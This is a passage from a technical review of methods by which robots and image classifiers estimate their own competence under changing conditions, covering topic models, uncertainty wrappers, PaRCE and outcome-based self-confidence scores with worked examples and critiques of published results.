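Allen checked the topic proportions in two ways. For stability, she measured how much they changed from one frame to the next, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k}$$

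The divergence is zero when two sets of proportions are identical. It is 0.02 between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and 0.90 between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). On two simulated drives, it appeared by eye to vary smoothly between frames.

For consistency, the robot followed roughly the same path through ten simulated environments that differed in conditions such as snow or rain. The topics changed along the path in a similar pattern each time, and the night environment stood out from most of the others. Allen makes no quantitative claim about either result. Both results could occur even if the topics tracked the scenery well but were of little use for predicting the agent's success. It would be more informative to test whether topic proportions differ between images on which the agent fails and images on which it succeeds.

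### Adding strategy and performance data

A topic model trained only on images groups whatever occurs together in them. Trees may fill half the picture and account for several topics even if they never affect the agent, while a few drops on the lens may be too rare to have a topic of their own. Allen calls the topic proportions a "compact sufficient statistic" of past experience. In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary that loses nothing relevant. But relevance depends on the question, and a model trained to explain visual words may discard details that matter for spotting obstacles.

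Allen's own results showed signs of this. Most topics contributed about equally to the performance predictions, and she suspected that the predictor needed all of them because the relevant information was spread across topics. She wanted topics tied more closely to the task. A system that looks for aeroplanes, for example, would have a topic for airports that didn't also include grass and roads. She proposed feeding the agent's activations and human labels into the topic model alongside the sensor data.

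Planer and Sierchio's 2022 version similarly includes measurements of strategy and performance while the model learns its topics. This is like adding words to each document. Besides its visual words, an image could contain a strategy word such as "strategy 8" and a performance word such as "large distance error". If drops on the lens often appear together with large errors, a topic that covers both explains the data better than one that groups the drops with trees.

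On the road, the monitor doesn't have the true distance to the obstacle, so it can't supply the performance word. It can still estimate the topic proportions from the visual words, because this kind of model works even when some data is missing. When the performance word is available, the engineers need to count it many times, because one word among 500 visual words would otherwise barely influence the topics.

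Planer and Sierchio call the resulting conditions "much more useful" and report that the system correctly identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled the agent's competency. They give no figure for topics learned from images alone, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The change also makes the description specific to one agent. If the engineers replace the detector, they may have to relearn the topics, whereas they could keep topics learned from images alone and retrain only the performance predictor.

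### Naming the topics

The model identifies topics only by number. Allen's team named some of them automatically by running the images through the original AlexNet. In a simulated environment with lava-like ground, AlexNet labelled many images "volcano", and the software attached that word to Topic 9.

People supplied other names for the topics. An expert proposed ten labels, including "dark", "shadow", "building close" and "object off to left side", and an annotator applied them to images as part of about 4.5 hours of labelling work. The software then transferred the labels from images to topics. For example, if most images with a high share of a topic are labelled "dark", that label becomes more probable for the topic.

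Some topics were easier to interpret than others. Topics 1 and 15 both corresponded to dark images, while Topic 19 seemed to correspond to buildings and Topic 0 to a concrete barrier. High shares of Topic 7 occurred with unusual lighting or a wall filling the view. Topic 16 had no pattern a person could see, although it was among the topics that most influenced a strategy prediction. A label such as "volcano" can also suggest more than the topic contains, since the robot never saw one. An operator who reads "dark" for two topics can't tell how they differ.

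Adding performance data didn't solve this problem. In *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics*, Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) acknowledge that MindfuL's topics don't map directly onto human concepts, which limits their value as explanations. They propose generating meaningful labels automatically. Some of the difficulty may be unavoidable. If drops on the lens and low sun cause the same errors, a single topic covering both could predict performance very well but have no ordinary name.

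### Asking a person about new places

A monitor can also start with no performance records and collect judgements as it goes. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, call their version CA-zero. It runs each camera image through MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network small enough for a moving robot, and keeps the network's feature vector as a description of the place. It then measures the distance *d* to the nearest vector in its memory and converts it to a familiarity score:

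$$P(\text{known}) = e^{-d^2/S^2}$$

The researchers set the scale *S* using MIT Places, a database of scene photographs. They chose *S* so that a place and its nearest neighbour in the database, such as a park and a forest, score 0.5 on average. A new place at half the typical distance between such neighbours scores roughly 0.84, and one at twice the typical distance scores 0.06.

If the familiarity score is below a threshold, the robot asks a person whether it is competent in that place and stores the answer with the vector. Otherwise, CA-zero uses the answer for the nearest stored place. A corridor with a familiarity of 0.84 gets a competence score of +0.84 if its nearest neighbour was marked competent, and −0.84 if not. Competence scores don't measure success rates, so a place where the agent succeeds 99% of the time and one where it succeeds 96% of the time could both score +0.84.

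The demonstration used recorded images from a robot in an office building, whose task was to find people. At the start, a person confirmed that the robot was competent in the corridor, and the robot needed no further answers for the other corridors. In a lab room, people were sitting down or hidden behind desks, so the person marked the robot as incompetent there. The robot needed no help when it repeated the route.

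This shows that the memory works, but the second run covered the same rooms, and Burghouts and colleagues give no error rates. The description also captures the type of room, while the failures came from how people sat and what hid them. In this building, those causes varied with the type of room. CA-zero might underrate the robot in a lab where everyone was standing in plain view, and overrate it in a corridor full of furniture. When the robot passes places between two answers, CA-zero also assigns each place to one of those answers. This reduces the number of questions, but nobody has judged the robot in those places.

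### Inferring conditions from the robot's movements

A camera can't detect a worn motor and may not show that a floor is slippery. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) inferred such conditions from how a four-legged robot moved. Their simulator provided 17 values that affect walking: the mass and position of the load, the strength of 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the local terrain height. One network compressed these into a vector of eight numbers, and a control policy used the vector, the robot's current state and its last action to choose the next movement. They trained the network and the policy together, so the vector retained information that helped the robot walk.

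Outside the simulator, the robot can't measure all 17 values. A second network therefore estimates the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. This is possible because the joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the difference depends on the load and the ground. The researchers trained the second network to match the true eight numbers from the simulator. They included walks controlled using its own poor early estimates, so that the training data contained stumbles as well as smooth walking.

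In simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimated vector, 76.2% with the true vector, and 52.1% without adaptation. When a network estimated the 17 physical values directly, the robot succeeded in only 56.5% of trials. A description that discards some physical detail can therefore be more useful than an attempt to recover all of it.

Kumar and colleagues also put plastic on the real robot's feet, and it crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, two of the eight numbers changed when the robot began to slip. The robot soon recovered its rhythm, but those two numbers stayed at their new levels while the surface was still slippery. A monitor needs a signal that persists like this, because a robot can look steady and still be more likely to fall.

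But in these experiments, the walking policy used the vector to choose actions. Kumar and colleagues' main results don't test how well it predicts falls, and *Coupling Vision and Proprioception for Navigation of Legged Robots* (2021), which reuses the eight-number design, also feeds the vector to the walking policy. A vector that works well for control may predict failure poorly. It encodes how the robot should adjust its behaviour, so two surfaces that call for the same adjustment can get the same vector even if the robot falls much more often on one of them.

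The simulator can test this by recording the vector and any fall that follows over thousands of walks. The performance predictor should be trained on the estimated vectors, since those are all it will have on the real robot. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) took a similar precaution with a two-legged robot's control policy. After the original training, the researchers trained the policy further on the imperfect estimates, and its performance improved.

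The vector is also unavoidably delayed because it can reflect the oil only after the robot has stepped in it, while a camera might show the patch from several metres away.

### Embeddings from pretrained vision models

CA-zero's feature vector is a small example of an embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image on the way to its final output. Engineers can also describe conditions using embeddings from a much larger network already trained on millions of varied images. These embeddings can reflect whole objects and scenes, and engineers don't have to build a vocabulary of corners or learn topics to use them.

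The main risk is that the network has learned to discard information the competency monitor needs. A network trained to recognise a street in any weather works best if the street has similar embeddings in sun and rain, but the monitor needs those embeddings to differ. Some trace of the rain usually survives, and engineers can check for it by training a simple classifier to predict the weather from the embedding. However, the embedding must also separate rain that causes failures from rain that doesn't, which this check doesn't test.

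Another option is to use the agent's own embeddings, as Majumdar and colleagues did in their predictions for the robot arm. These embeddings contain the information that the agent acts on, so they are a natural place to look for signs of a problem. However, if the agent's network has lost the faint outline of an embankment at dusk, its embedding may look just like that of an open road. A separate network might have kept the outline, but running one takes extra computing time. Burghouts and colleagues chose MobileNetV2 because their robot had little computing time to spare.

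Pretrained models can also make descriptions easier to explain. Burghouts and colleagues' second method, CA-expert, starts from a written statement such as "not competent in nature environments". It compares the camera image with known types of scene, and uses word2vec, which places words with related meanings close together, to compare the names of those scenes with the statement. A park looks somewhat like a forest, and "forest" is close to "nature", so the park gets an incompetence score of about 0.5, while a computer desk scores near zero.

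Newer models such as CLIP, trained on images with their captions, can compare an image directly with a phrase. An operator could use one to measure how closely a scene matches "rain on the lens". This would name the condition, but engineers would still need performance records to find out whether it affects the agent.

### Choosing a description

For the small vehicle, topic proportions make sense if the engineers have plenty of recorded drives and the operator needs to trace a low estimate back to something in the scene. In the published evidence covered here, they are the only description that has been used in a complete monitor with a performance predictor. A pretrained embedding takes less work to set up and is a sensible baseline, since a specially trained topic model is worth the effort only if it performs better. CA-zero suits a robot that has no test records but usually has a person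 nearby who can see how well it is doing. It would be a poor fit for a 99% standard, because a person watching a few approaches can't tell 99% from 96%.

A vector inferred from movement covers conditions that the others can miss, so it works best as an addition to one of them. For example, a vehicle that normally brakes at 3 m/s² might have to detect obstacles 20 metres away when travelling at 10 m/s. If a slippery road limits braking to 2 m/s², the required distance rises to 28 metres. A detector that first reports obstacles at 22 metres would then no longer meet the standard, even if the camera's view is as clear as before.

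The engineers can compare the candidate descriptions by training the same kind of performance predictor on each one and testing the predictors on the same held-out drives. Some of those drives should come from places absent from the training data. Otherwise, a description that only identifies individual streets could score well because the predictor can learn where the agent failed before.

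## Predicting performance from the current conditions

Engineers train the performance predictor on test results. Each trial supplies a description *z* of the conditions, such as an image's topic proportions, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the agent met the standard and 0 if it did not. Training adjusts the predictor so that its estimated chance of success, *p*, fits the outcomes, usually by minimising the average of

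$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

If 100 trials share one description and 80 of them succeeded, the predictor's average log loss is 0.64 when it outputs 95% and 0.50, the lowest possible value, when it outputs 80%. The predictor therefore learns the success rate for those conditions. In practice two descriptions are almost never identical, so it has to estimate the rate from trials with similar descriptions.

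The outcomes used to train the predictor must come from data the agent did not learn from. Suppose the agent trained on 1,000 rainy images and now gets 97% of them right, partly because it has memorised them, but gets only 80% of new rainy images right. A predictor trained on the outcomes for the original 1,000 images will output 97% whenever it rains. It will also have just 30 failures to learn from, and these may be unusual cases such as mislabelled images.

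The simplest solution is to set some drives aside before training the agent. If data is scarce, the engineers can divide the drives into five parts and train five copies of the agent, each on four parts, then record how each copy does on the part it has not seen. This gives a fair outcome for every drive, although each copy has a fifth less training data than the final agent. Each drive has to stay within one part, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same image. Testing the predictor requires more drives that neither the agent nor the predictor has seen. It also requires many cases, because a single 80% forecast is compatible with both success and failure. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018) points out that nobody can check a single uncertainty estimate on its own.

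### Predicting the strategy

MindfuL has two predictors that use topic proportions as input. Allen considered predicting directly from the images, but that would have tied the system to a fixed set of sensors and made it harder to trace a low estimate to a condition.

One predictor estimates which strategy the agent will use. To define the strategies, Allen's team recorded the 4,096 activations in the second-to-last layer of the obstacle classifier for each image. They reduced each set of activations to a point on a two-dimensional map with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar patterns close together. They then used k-means to sort nearby points into 11 groups, partly because adding more groups barely brought the points within each group closer together. People could interpret nine of the 11. One consisted of night images with few visible features, and others corresponded to shadows or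 red objects.

An earlier experiment by Allen gives some reason to expect that an agent's strategy helps predict its success. In a simulated game, an agent chased a faster target, and Allen grouped the agent's activations over whole games into 13 strategies. The agent won every game in three of these groups. However, she chose 13 groups because that number best separated wins from losses, so the clean separation is partly a result of that choice.

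For the obstacle classifier, a neural network predicted the right strategy for 30,561 of 48,000 images, or 64%. Allen compares this with 11% for random guessing, although one in 11 is 9%. A tougher baseline is always naming the largest group, which would score that group's share of the images. Unless one group held most of the images, 64% is still a real improvement. Merging groups that the predictor often confused would have raised the score to about 85% but left only four broad strategies. The 64% may not carry over to new scenes, because the number of images is almost the same as in the training set, which had 48,034.

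An accuracy of 64% is too low for a monitor to treat an unexpected strategy as a warning sign, because the expected and actual strategies would differ on 36% of images even if the agent's behavior had not changed. Planer and Sierchio report 90% accuracy for their later version, which would reduce this to 10%, but they used a different agent, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### Predicting whether the agent is right

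MindfuL's performance predictor estimates whether the classifier's answer, "blocked" or "free", is correct. Its inputs are the topic proportions and the probability the classifier assigns to "blocked".

On the training images, the classifier was right 45,951 times out of 48,034, or 96%, and the predictor correctly judged whether the classifier was right 98.8% of the time. Always predicting "correct" would have scored 96%. The predictor made roughly 580 mistakes, so even if all of them were missed failures, it caught at least about 1,500 of the classifier's 2,083 errors. The predictor would be a useful monitor if it worked as well on new images.

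On test images with a different arrangement of obstacles, including some new ones, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69% and that of MindfuL's predictor fell to 68%. Always predicting that the classifier was correct would have been right 69% of the time, without looking at the images. A predictor has to beat this base rate to show that its inputs contributed anything, and MindfuL's did not. Allen describes the predictor's result as much better than the 50% expected by chance, but that comparison is too easy.

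Allen concludes that the topics capture enough about the environment for an informed prediction. The test accuracy doesn't support this, because a predictor that ignored the topics would have done as well.

This accuracy doesn't prove that the predictor was useless either, because predictors with the same accuracy can catch different numbers of failures. A predictor with 320 mistakes might have missed all 310 failures and raised 10 false alarms, which would make it worthless. Or it might have missed 160 failures and raised 160 false alarms. It would then have caught 150 failures with 310 warnings, so 48% of its warnings would have been justified, compared with 31% for warnings issued at random, and an operator might well want to use it.

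Accuracy is also a poor target because the operator needs the probability of success. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time in rain and nothing in the description distinguishes the images it gets right from those it gets wrong, the most accurate yes-or-no prediction for every rainy image is "correct". A predictor trained for accuracy would therefore never warn about rain, even though 80% is far below the operator's 99% standard.

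The predictor's training may explain part of the collapse. The predictor appears to have learned from the classifier's results on the classifier's own training images, which it got 96% right. Allen suspects that the classifier was overtrained on those images. If so, those results made the classifier look far more reliable than it was. Planer and Sierchio's later version also measured competency on the agent's training images, so its better scores don't show that this problem went away. The new obstacles are another likely cause of the collapse, since neither model had encountered them before.

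### Tracing a prediction to its causes

When the estimate falls, the operator will want to know which condition is responsible. MindfuL uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the current prediction and the average prediction among the predictor's inputs. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the predicted success averages 90% but falls to 70% on a dark, rainy evening. The task is to divide the loss of 20 percentage points between two topics, one for darkness and one for rain. If the predictor had only the value for darkness and averaged over rain, it would output 84%. If it had only the value for rain and averaged over darkness, it would output 88%.

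| Order in which the predictor receives the topics | Change due to darkness | Change due to rain |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness, then rain | 90% to 84%: −6 | 84% to 70%: −14 |
| Rain, then darkness | 88% to 70%: −18 | 90% to 88%: −2 |
| Average | −12 | −8 |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full −20. Averaging over both orders matters because rain does much more harm in the dark than in daylight. For *m* topics, the value of topic *j* is

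$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where *S* runs over every set of topics that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction from the topics in *S* with the others averaged out. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the topics in *S* come before *j*. With 20 topics there are over half a million such sets for each topic. MindfuL uses SHAP, a family of methods for computing or approximating the values efficiently. The calculation took a thousandth of a second or less per image in Allen's timings.

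In MindfuL, the most influential input was the classifier's own probability for "blocked". A high value pushed the prediction towards "correct". The predictor therefore relied heavily on the agent's output, which a separate monitor should be able to check.

Shapley values also explain only the predictor. If the predictor has learned a coincidence in the training drives, the values will attribute the estimate to that coincidence. Another problem is that topic proportions always add up to 1. If the method holds a high share of "dark" fixed and fills in typical values for the other topics, the total can exceed 1, and the predictor receives a combination that no image could produce.

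### The cost of a two-second update

With 10,000 stored images, MindfuL took 1.83 seconds to produce a full update. Allen considers this faster than a user would want, which is reasonable for an analyst who checks images at a desk. But a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 27 metres in that time. With braking limited to 3 m/s², the agent has to detect a stationary obstacle 42 metres ahead to stop in time. If the monitor takes two seconds to process an image captured at that point, the warning arrives when the car is 12 metres from the obstacle.

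The delay can be longer if the monitor finishes processing one image before it captures the next. A change in the light just after a capture then does not affect the estimate until the end of the following update. Each update takes 1.83 seconds, so the delay can be up to 3.7 seconds, or 55 metres of travel.

The monitor could respond sooner, however, if it sent the bare estimate to the vehicle before composing the explanation for the operator. Writing the explanation took 0.92 seconds, largely because this step also searches the stored images for similar ones. Topic encoding took 0.74 seconds and the performance predictor only 0.04, so the estimate could reach the vehicle in about 0.8 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 12 metres. That would be fast enough for conditions that change slowly, such as nightfall or a gathering storm, but too slow to judge whether the detector has missed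 an obstacle directly ahead.

### Uncertainty wrappers

The wrapper in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) treats the agent as a black box, sorts cases into groups with similar error rates, and gives an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong in each group.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how to group cases with a decision tree. Engineers list factors that could affect the input, such as rain or dirt on the lens, and choose a way to measure each one. They could detect rain, for example, with a sensor or a small network that recognises it in the image. An algorithm then builds the tree, which divides the cases by one question at a time, such as whether it is raining, whether it is dark, or whether the pedestrian is more than 15 metres away. The algorithm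 selects the questions that best separate the agent's errors from its correct answers. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf, which is one group of cases.

The engineers then discard the error rates from the data used to build the tree and measure them again on fresh data. They do this because the algorithm searched for splits that separate groups with low error rates from groups with high ones, and some of the differences it found will be due to chance.

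Take a leaf for rain after dark. In the fresh data it contains 400 cases, and the agent was wrong in 20 of them. The observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be higher. A standard way to find the upper limit *u* is to ask how high the true rate could be before 20 or fewer errors became too unlikely:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{20} \binom{400}{i} u^i (1-u)^{400-i} = 1 - \text{confidence}$$

At 95% confidence, *u* is 7.2%, and at 99.9% it is 9.3%. The monitor would report a success rate of at least 92.8% or 90.7%, depending on how cautious the operator wants to be. Neither is close to the 99% standard, so the vehicle needs a fallback whenever a case lands in this leaf. At 99.9% confidence, even 400 cases without an error give a limit of 1.7%, and a leaf needs 688 such cases to bring the limit below 1%.

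The stricter 99.9% level guards against lucky results, as in the vehicle's 60 test combinations. In a tree with 256 leaves, an average of up to about 13 limits may be too low at the 95% level, compared with about 0.25 at the 99.9% level.

The limit applies to the average case in the leaf. Suppose 200 of the 400 cases were drizzle, with 2 errors, and the other 200 were heavy rain, with 18. The error rate in heavy rain is then 9%, which is above the leaf's 95% confidence limit. If the rain sensor only outputs "wet" or "dry", the tree can't separate drizzle from heavy rain. The wrapper's list of factors is therefore its main weakness, though anyone can read the tree and see which conditions it combines.

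The calculation also assumes that the agent is operating where its designers intended. A wrapper for German traffic signs might use GPS to estimate the chance that the car is still in Germany. Since engineers can't collect representative data from everywhere else, Kläs and Sembach count every answer outside the intended area as wrong. If there is a 98% chance that the car is inside the area and the leaf's error limit is 7.2%, the reported chance of success is at least 0.98 × 0.928, or about 91%.

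A tree's estimate can jump at the sharp boundaries between its leaves. A pedestrian at 14.9 metres may fall in one leaf and a pedestrian at 15.1 metres in another with a much higher error limit, so the estimate can flicker as the car moves. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps, using a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The most promising was a random forest, which averages many trees built from different samples of the data. Another method let a case belong partly to several leaves. All five produced smoother estimates but took longer to compute and were harder to interpret.

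Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed the method, explains in *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* that a system with limits for each situation doesn't always have to behave as if it were in the worst one. The small vehicle can therefore drive at full speed at noon and slow down only for rain after dark. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the idea to numerical medical data, and the separate estimates for each situation in *CUBICS* (2026) rest on the same principle.

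### Using several frames

A vehicle usually sees an object in many frames, and combining them should reduce errors. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested this in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), using series of photographs of German traffic signs, taken as a car approached. They added nine kinds of simulated defect, including rain, darkness, haze and a steamed-up lens, in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. They used separate series to train the network, calibrate the wrapper and test the result.

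The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. When it took a majority vote over its predictions for all the images of a sign so far, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% by the tenth image.

The uncertainty of the vote is harder to estimate. If each of three frames has a 10% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But dirt on the lens stays there from one frame to the next, so the network tends to repeat its mistakes. Multiplying the probabilities made the estimates badly overconfident. Using the highest uncertainty among the frames was safe, but so cautious that it lost most of the benefit of voting.

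Groß and colleagues instead gave the decision tree facts about the series, such as the share of earlier answers that agreed with the current vote and the total certainty behind that vote. The tree could then learn how much weight to give agreement between frames. Every leaf had at least 200 calibration cases, and the error limits had a confidence level of 99.9%. The wrapper gave its lowest error limit, 0.72%, for 65.9% of cases. It could therefore support a 99% standard about two thirds of the time, even though the network was right on only 92% of single images. The researchers measured no overconfidence on the test series.

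The limits warrant caution because they treat cases as independent, but 200 cases could come from only 20 approaches with ten images each, and some of those approaches could show the same sign under different simulated weather. The defects were also artificial. In real rain, the wrapper would depend on a sensor that sometimes mismeasures the rain, and the limits would hold only if the calibration data contained the same sensor errors.

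### PaRCE

Unlike MindfuL and the wrappers, *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) does not need a description of the conditions. It estimates the probability that an image classifier is correct, using the classifier's output and how well a second network can reconstruct the image.

That second network is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It trains on the same images as the classifier and has a matching structure. It should rebuild familiar scenes well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the classifier is out of its depth too. The basic idea is

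$$P(\text{correct}) \ge P(\text{correct} \mid \text{familiar}) \times P(\text{familiar})$$

As in the wrappers' treatment of foreign roads, unfamiliar images contribute nothing to the estimated chance of success. The classifier's largest softmax value stands in for the first factor. For the second, Pohland and Tomlin measure the reconstruction errors on images that the classifier did not train on, and record their mean μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub> for each class *c*. With *p*<sub>c</sub> as the classifier's probability for class *c* and ℓ as the new image's reconstruction error, the full score is

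$$\max_c p_c \times \sum_c p_c\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell - 2\mu_c}{\sigma_c} - z\right)\right]$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The constant *z* sets how large the reconstruction error can get before the score falls, and the standard deviation sets how steeply it falls. Suppose *z* is 0, every class has a mean error of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the largest softmax value is 0.95. An image with a reconstruction error of 16 scores 0.93. At 20 the score is 0.48, and at 24 it is 0.02.

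Pohland and Tomlin choose *z* so that the average score on the held-out images equals the classifier's accuracy on them. This calibrates the score only on average, so it can still be too high in rain.

PaRCE was tested on simulated images of the moon, German speed-limit signs and photographs of a park. Each test set also contained something absent from training: astronauts and buildings on the moon, a 20 km/h sign, and the area around the park's pavilion. The table shows how often PaRCE gave a randomly chosen image that the classifier got right a higher score than a randomly chosen image that it got wrong, or than an unfamiliar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

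| Comparison | Method | Moon | Speed signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | PaRCE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Right or wrong | Softmax alone | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Right or unfamiliar | PaRCE | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Right or unfamiliar | Softmax alone | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

PaRCE is very good at spotting unfamiliar images. However, it is no better than the softmax score it starts from at spotting ordinary mistakes on familiar images, and it is worse on two of the three datasets. In the park, a threshold low enough to miss only 5% of the classifier's mistakes would also flag 73% of its correct answers, so an operator would soon ignore the monitor.

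In another experiment, closer to the problem of changing conditions, Pohland and Tomlin altered the brightness, contrast, saturation, pixelation and noise of familiar images, and sorted the changes by how much they hurt the classifier. In 83% to 87% of comparisons, PaRCE scored images from harmless changes (accuracy above 90%) higher than images from severe ones (accuracy below 50%). Softmax alone did so in 57% of comparisons on the moon and park images and 80% on the signs. So PaRCE responds to conditions that reduce performance, without information about what those conditions are. But catching 95% of the images from severe changes also meant falsely flagging 68% to 77% of those from harmless ones.

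PaRCE took 0.02 to 0.09 seconds per image. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels less than 1.5 metres in that time. Pohland and Tomlin also mapped the unfamiliar parts of each image by hiding one region at a time and measuring how well a network could fill it in. These maps could help a vehicle distinguish a strange object in its path from one beside the road. They were accurate for images of the moon but poor for images of the park, probably because the software that divided the images into regions worked less well on the more complex scenes.

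For the small vehicle, the wrapper is the best starting point, because its engineers already have test results labelled by rain, light and distance, and the operator's standard requires a limit on the error rate. They could add the PaRCE score as another factor in the tree. If the model fails more often on low-scoring images in rain than on high-scoring ones, the tree can split that group, and a fresh set of rainy drives would provide a separate limit for each part. If it doesn't, the tree won't split the group, and the engineers will have lost only the time spent training the autoencoder.

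## Forecasting a whole task and revising the forecast on the way

The wrapper may show that the vehicle's detector succeeds on 99% of obstacles in the current conditions, but the dispatcher needs to know whether the vehicle will reach the depot. That also depends on whether the misses tend to happen on the same trips. Suppose the route has ten obstacles. If the misses are independent, the vehicle detects all ten on 90.4% of trips. If every miss comes from a dirty lens that hides all ten obstacles on one trip in a hundred, the vehicle detects all ten on 99% of trips.

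The vehicle's actions also change what it meets later. Each needless stop delays the vehicle, and after several it may drive the last stretch at dusk, when its detector is less reliable. A late turn around one obstacle can leave it too close to the next. An estimate for the current image does not account for these effects, so an agent that acts over time needs a forecast of the whole task.

### Simulating the task many times

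Outcome assessment makes this forecast by simulation. It uses a world model and the agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Starting from the current state, the policy picks an action and the world model draws a possible next state. The two alternate until the task ends. The monitor repeats this *N* times and counts the runs that meet the standard Σ:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{\text{number of simulated runs that meet } \Sigma}{N}$$

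More runs reduce the sampling error, but they can't correct a mistake in the world model. If the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, the forecast from 10,000 runs will be precise but wrong.

For the small vehicle, the engineers can build the performance predictor into the simulation. Whenever the simulated vehicle approaches an obstacle, the program makes the detector miss it with the probability that the predictor gives for those conditions. The program should set the lens to clean or dirty once per run and keep that setting throughout. Otherwise it will simulate the misses as independent and give 90.4% even when 99% is correct.

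### Scoring how far outcomes fall from the standard

A count of successes treats a delivery one minute late the same as one that never arrives. Israelsen and colleagues therefore score the size of each gain and loss as well. Let *z* measure the outcome of a run, with higher values better, and let *z*\* be the lowest acceptable value. *U* is the average amount by which runs exceed *z*\*, with failed runs counted as zero, and *L* is the average shortfall, with successful runs counted as zero. In its simplest form the score is

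$$I_O = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

It is 1 when every run exceeds the standard, −1 when every run falls short, and 0 when gains and losses balance.

Suppose the vehicle has to arrive within 20 minutes. In 80 of 100 simulated runs it arrives 2 minutes early, and in the other 20 it arrives 12 minutes late. *U* is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and *L* is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, so the score is −0.2. If the late runs were only 2 minutes late, *L* would be 0.4 and the score would be 0.6, even though the chance of success would still be 80%. A simpler version of the score ignores the size of gains and losses, so *U* is the probability of success *p* and *L* is the probability of failure. The score is then 2*p* − 1, which is 0.6 in both cases.

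An operator could easily misread the version of the score that includes size. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, an agent is equally likely to beat the standard by 25 points or miss it by 5, and its score is about 0.67. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), which ran 100 simulations for each task, divided such scores into five labels from "very bad" to "very good" and labeled scores between 0.25 and 0.75 "good". On that scale, the agent in the example would be labeled "good" even though it fails half the time. An operator who needs a 99% chance of success should therefore see the probability of success first, with the score as a guide to how bad the failures would be.

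Some tasks have several outcomes that don't share a unit, such as arrival time and damage. A variant called generalized outcome assessment ranks the possible combinations from worst to best. It weights the probability of each acceptable rank by 1 at the standard (the lowest acceptable rank), 2 one rank above it, and so on. It weights the probabilities of unacceptable ranks the same way, starting with 1 just below the standard and increasing downward. Suppose the vehicle has a 0.1 probability of breaking down, 0.2 of arriving late and 0.7 of arriving on time. If only an on-time arrival is acceptable, the gains are 0.7 and the losses are 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a score of 0.27. If a late arrival is also acceptable, the gains are 1.6, the losses are 0.1 and the score is 0.88.

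These weights treat each step between ranks as equally important, and someone has to decide whether that is right. The operator can avoid the problem by asking for a separate probability for each outcome. Israelsen and colleagues also suggest recomputing the score under different standards, which would show the dispatcher how confidence changes as the deadline moves from 15 minutes to 20 or 25.

### The five factors of machine self-confidence

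An agent that plans well can still get a low score. Israelsen and colleagues gave their doughnut truck the best possible policy for its model of the road network and simulated 10,000 runs. The motorcycle gang still caught the truck slightly more often than it reached its customer, and the score was below zero. In another comparison, the truck used the best policy for each network, but the score rose as the network offered more routes to the customer and more ways to escape.

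A high score can be misleading as well, because it assumes that the goal, the world model and the plan are sound. Israelsen and colleagues therefore make outcome assessment one of five factors in a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC:

| Factor | Question | A change that would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Did the agent turn the instructions into the right goal? | The supervisor gives new instructions that the software may misinterpret |
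| Model and data validity | Does the agent's model match the real world? | The model divides roads and time into coarser steps |
| Solver quality | Is the agent's way of finding a plan good enough for this task? | The planner examines fewer possible futures |
| Outcome assessment | Will the plan lead to acceptable outcomes? | The supervisor adds a distant stop or shortens the deadline |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks go before? | The truck did badly on the same roads |

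The factors interact. A more detailed model of the roads is closer to reality, but the planner may need more time to find an equally good route. If it doesn't get that time, the added detail improves model validity but lowers solver quality.

Israelsen and colleagues give detailed calculations only for outcome assessment and solver quality. To judge a solver, they compare the rewards its plans earn in simulation with those of a reference solver, measuring how far apart the two reward distributions are and which is higher. Computing the reference plan for every new road network would take too long, so a trained model predicts how that plan would perform.

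The lack of a way to calculate model validity is the most serious gap for a vehicle in changing weather. If the world model includes only dry roads, outcome assessment can give a near-perfect score in heavy rain. Averaging the five factors wouldn't help much, because one bad factor can invalidate the others. If model validity is 0 and the other four factors are 1, the average is still 0.8, even though the forecast has no basis.

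### A generative world model

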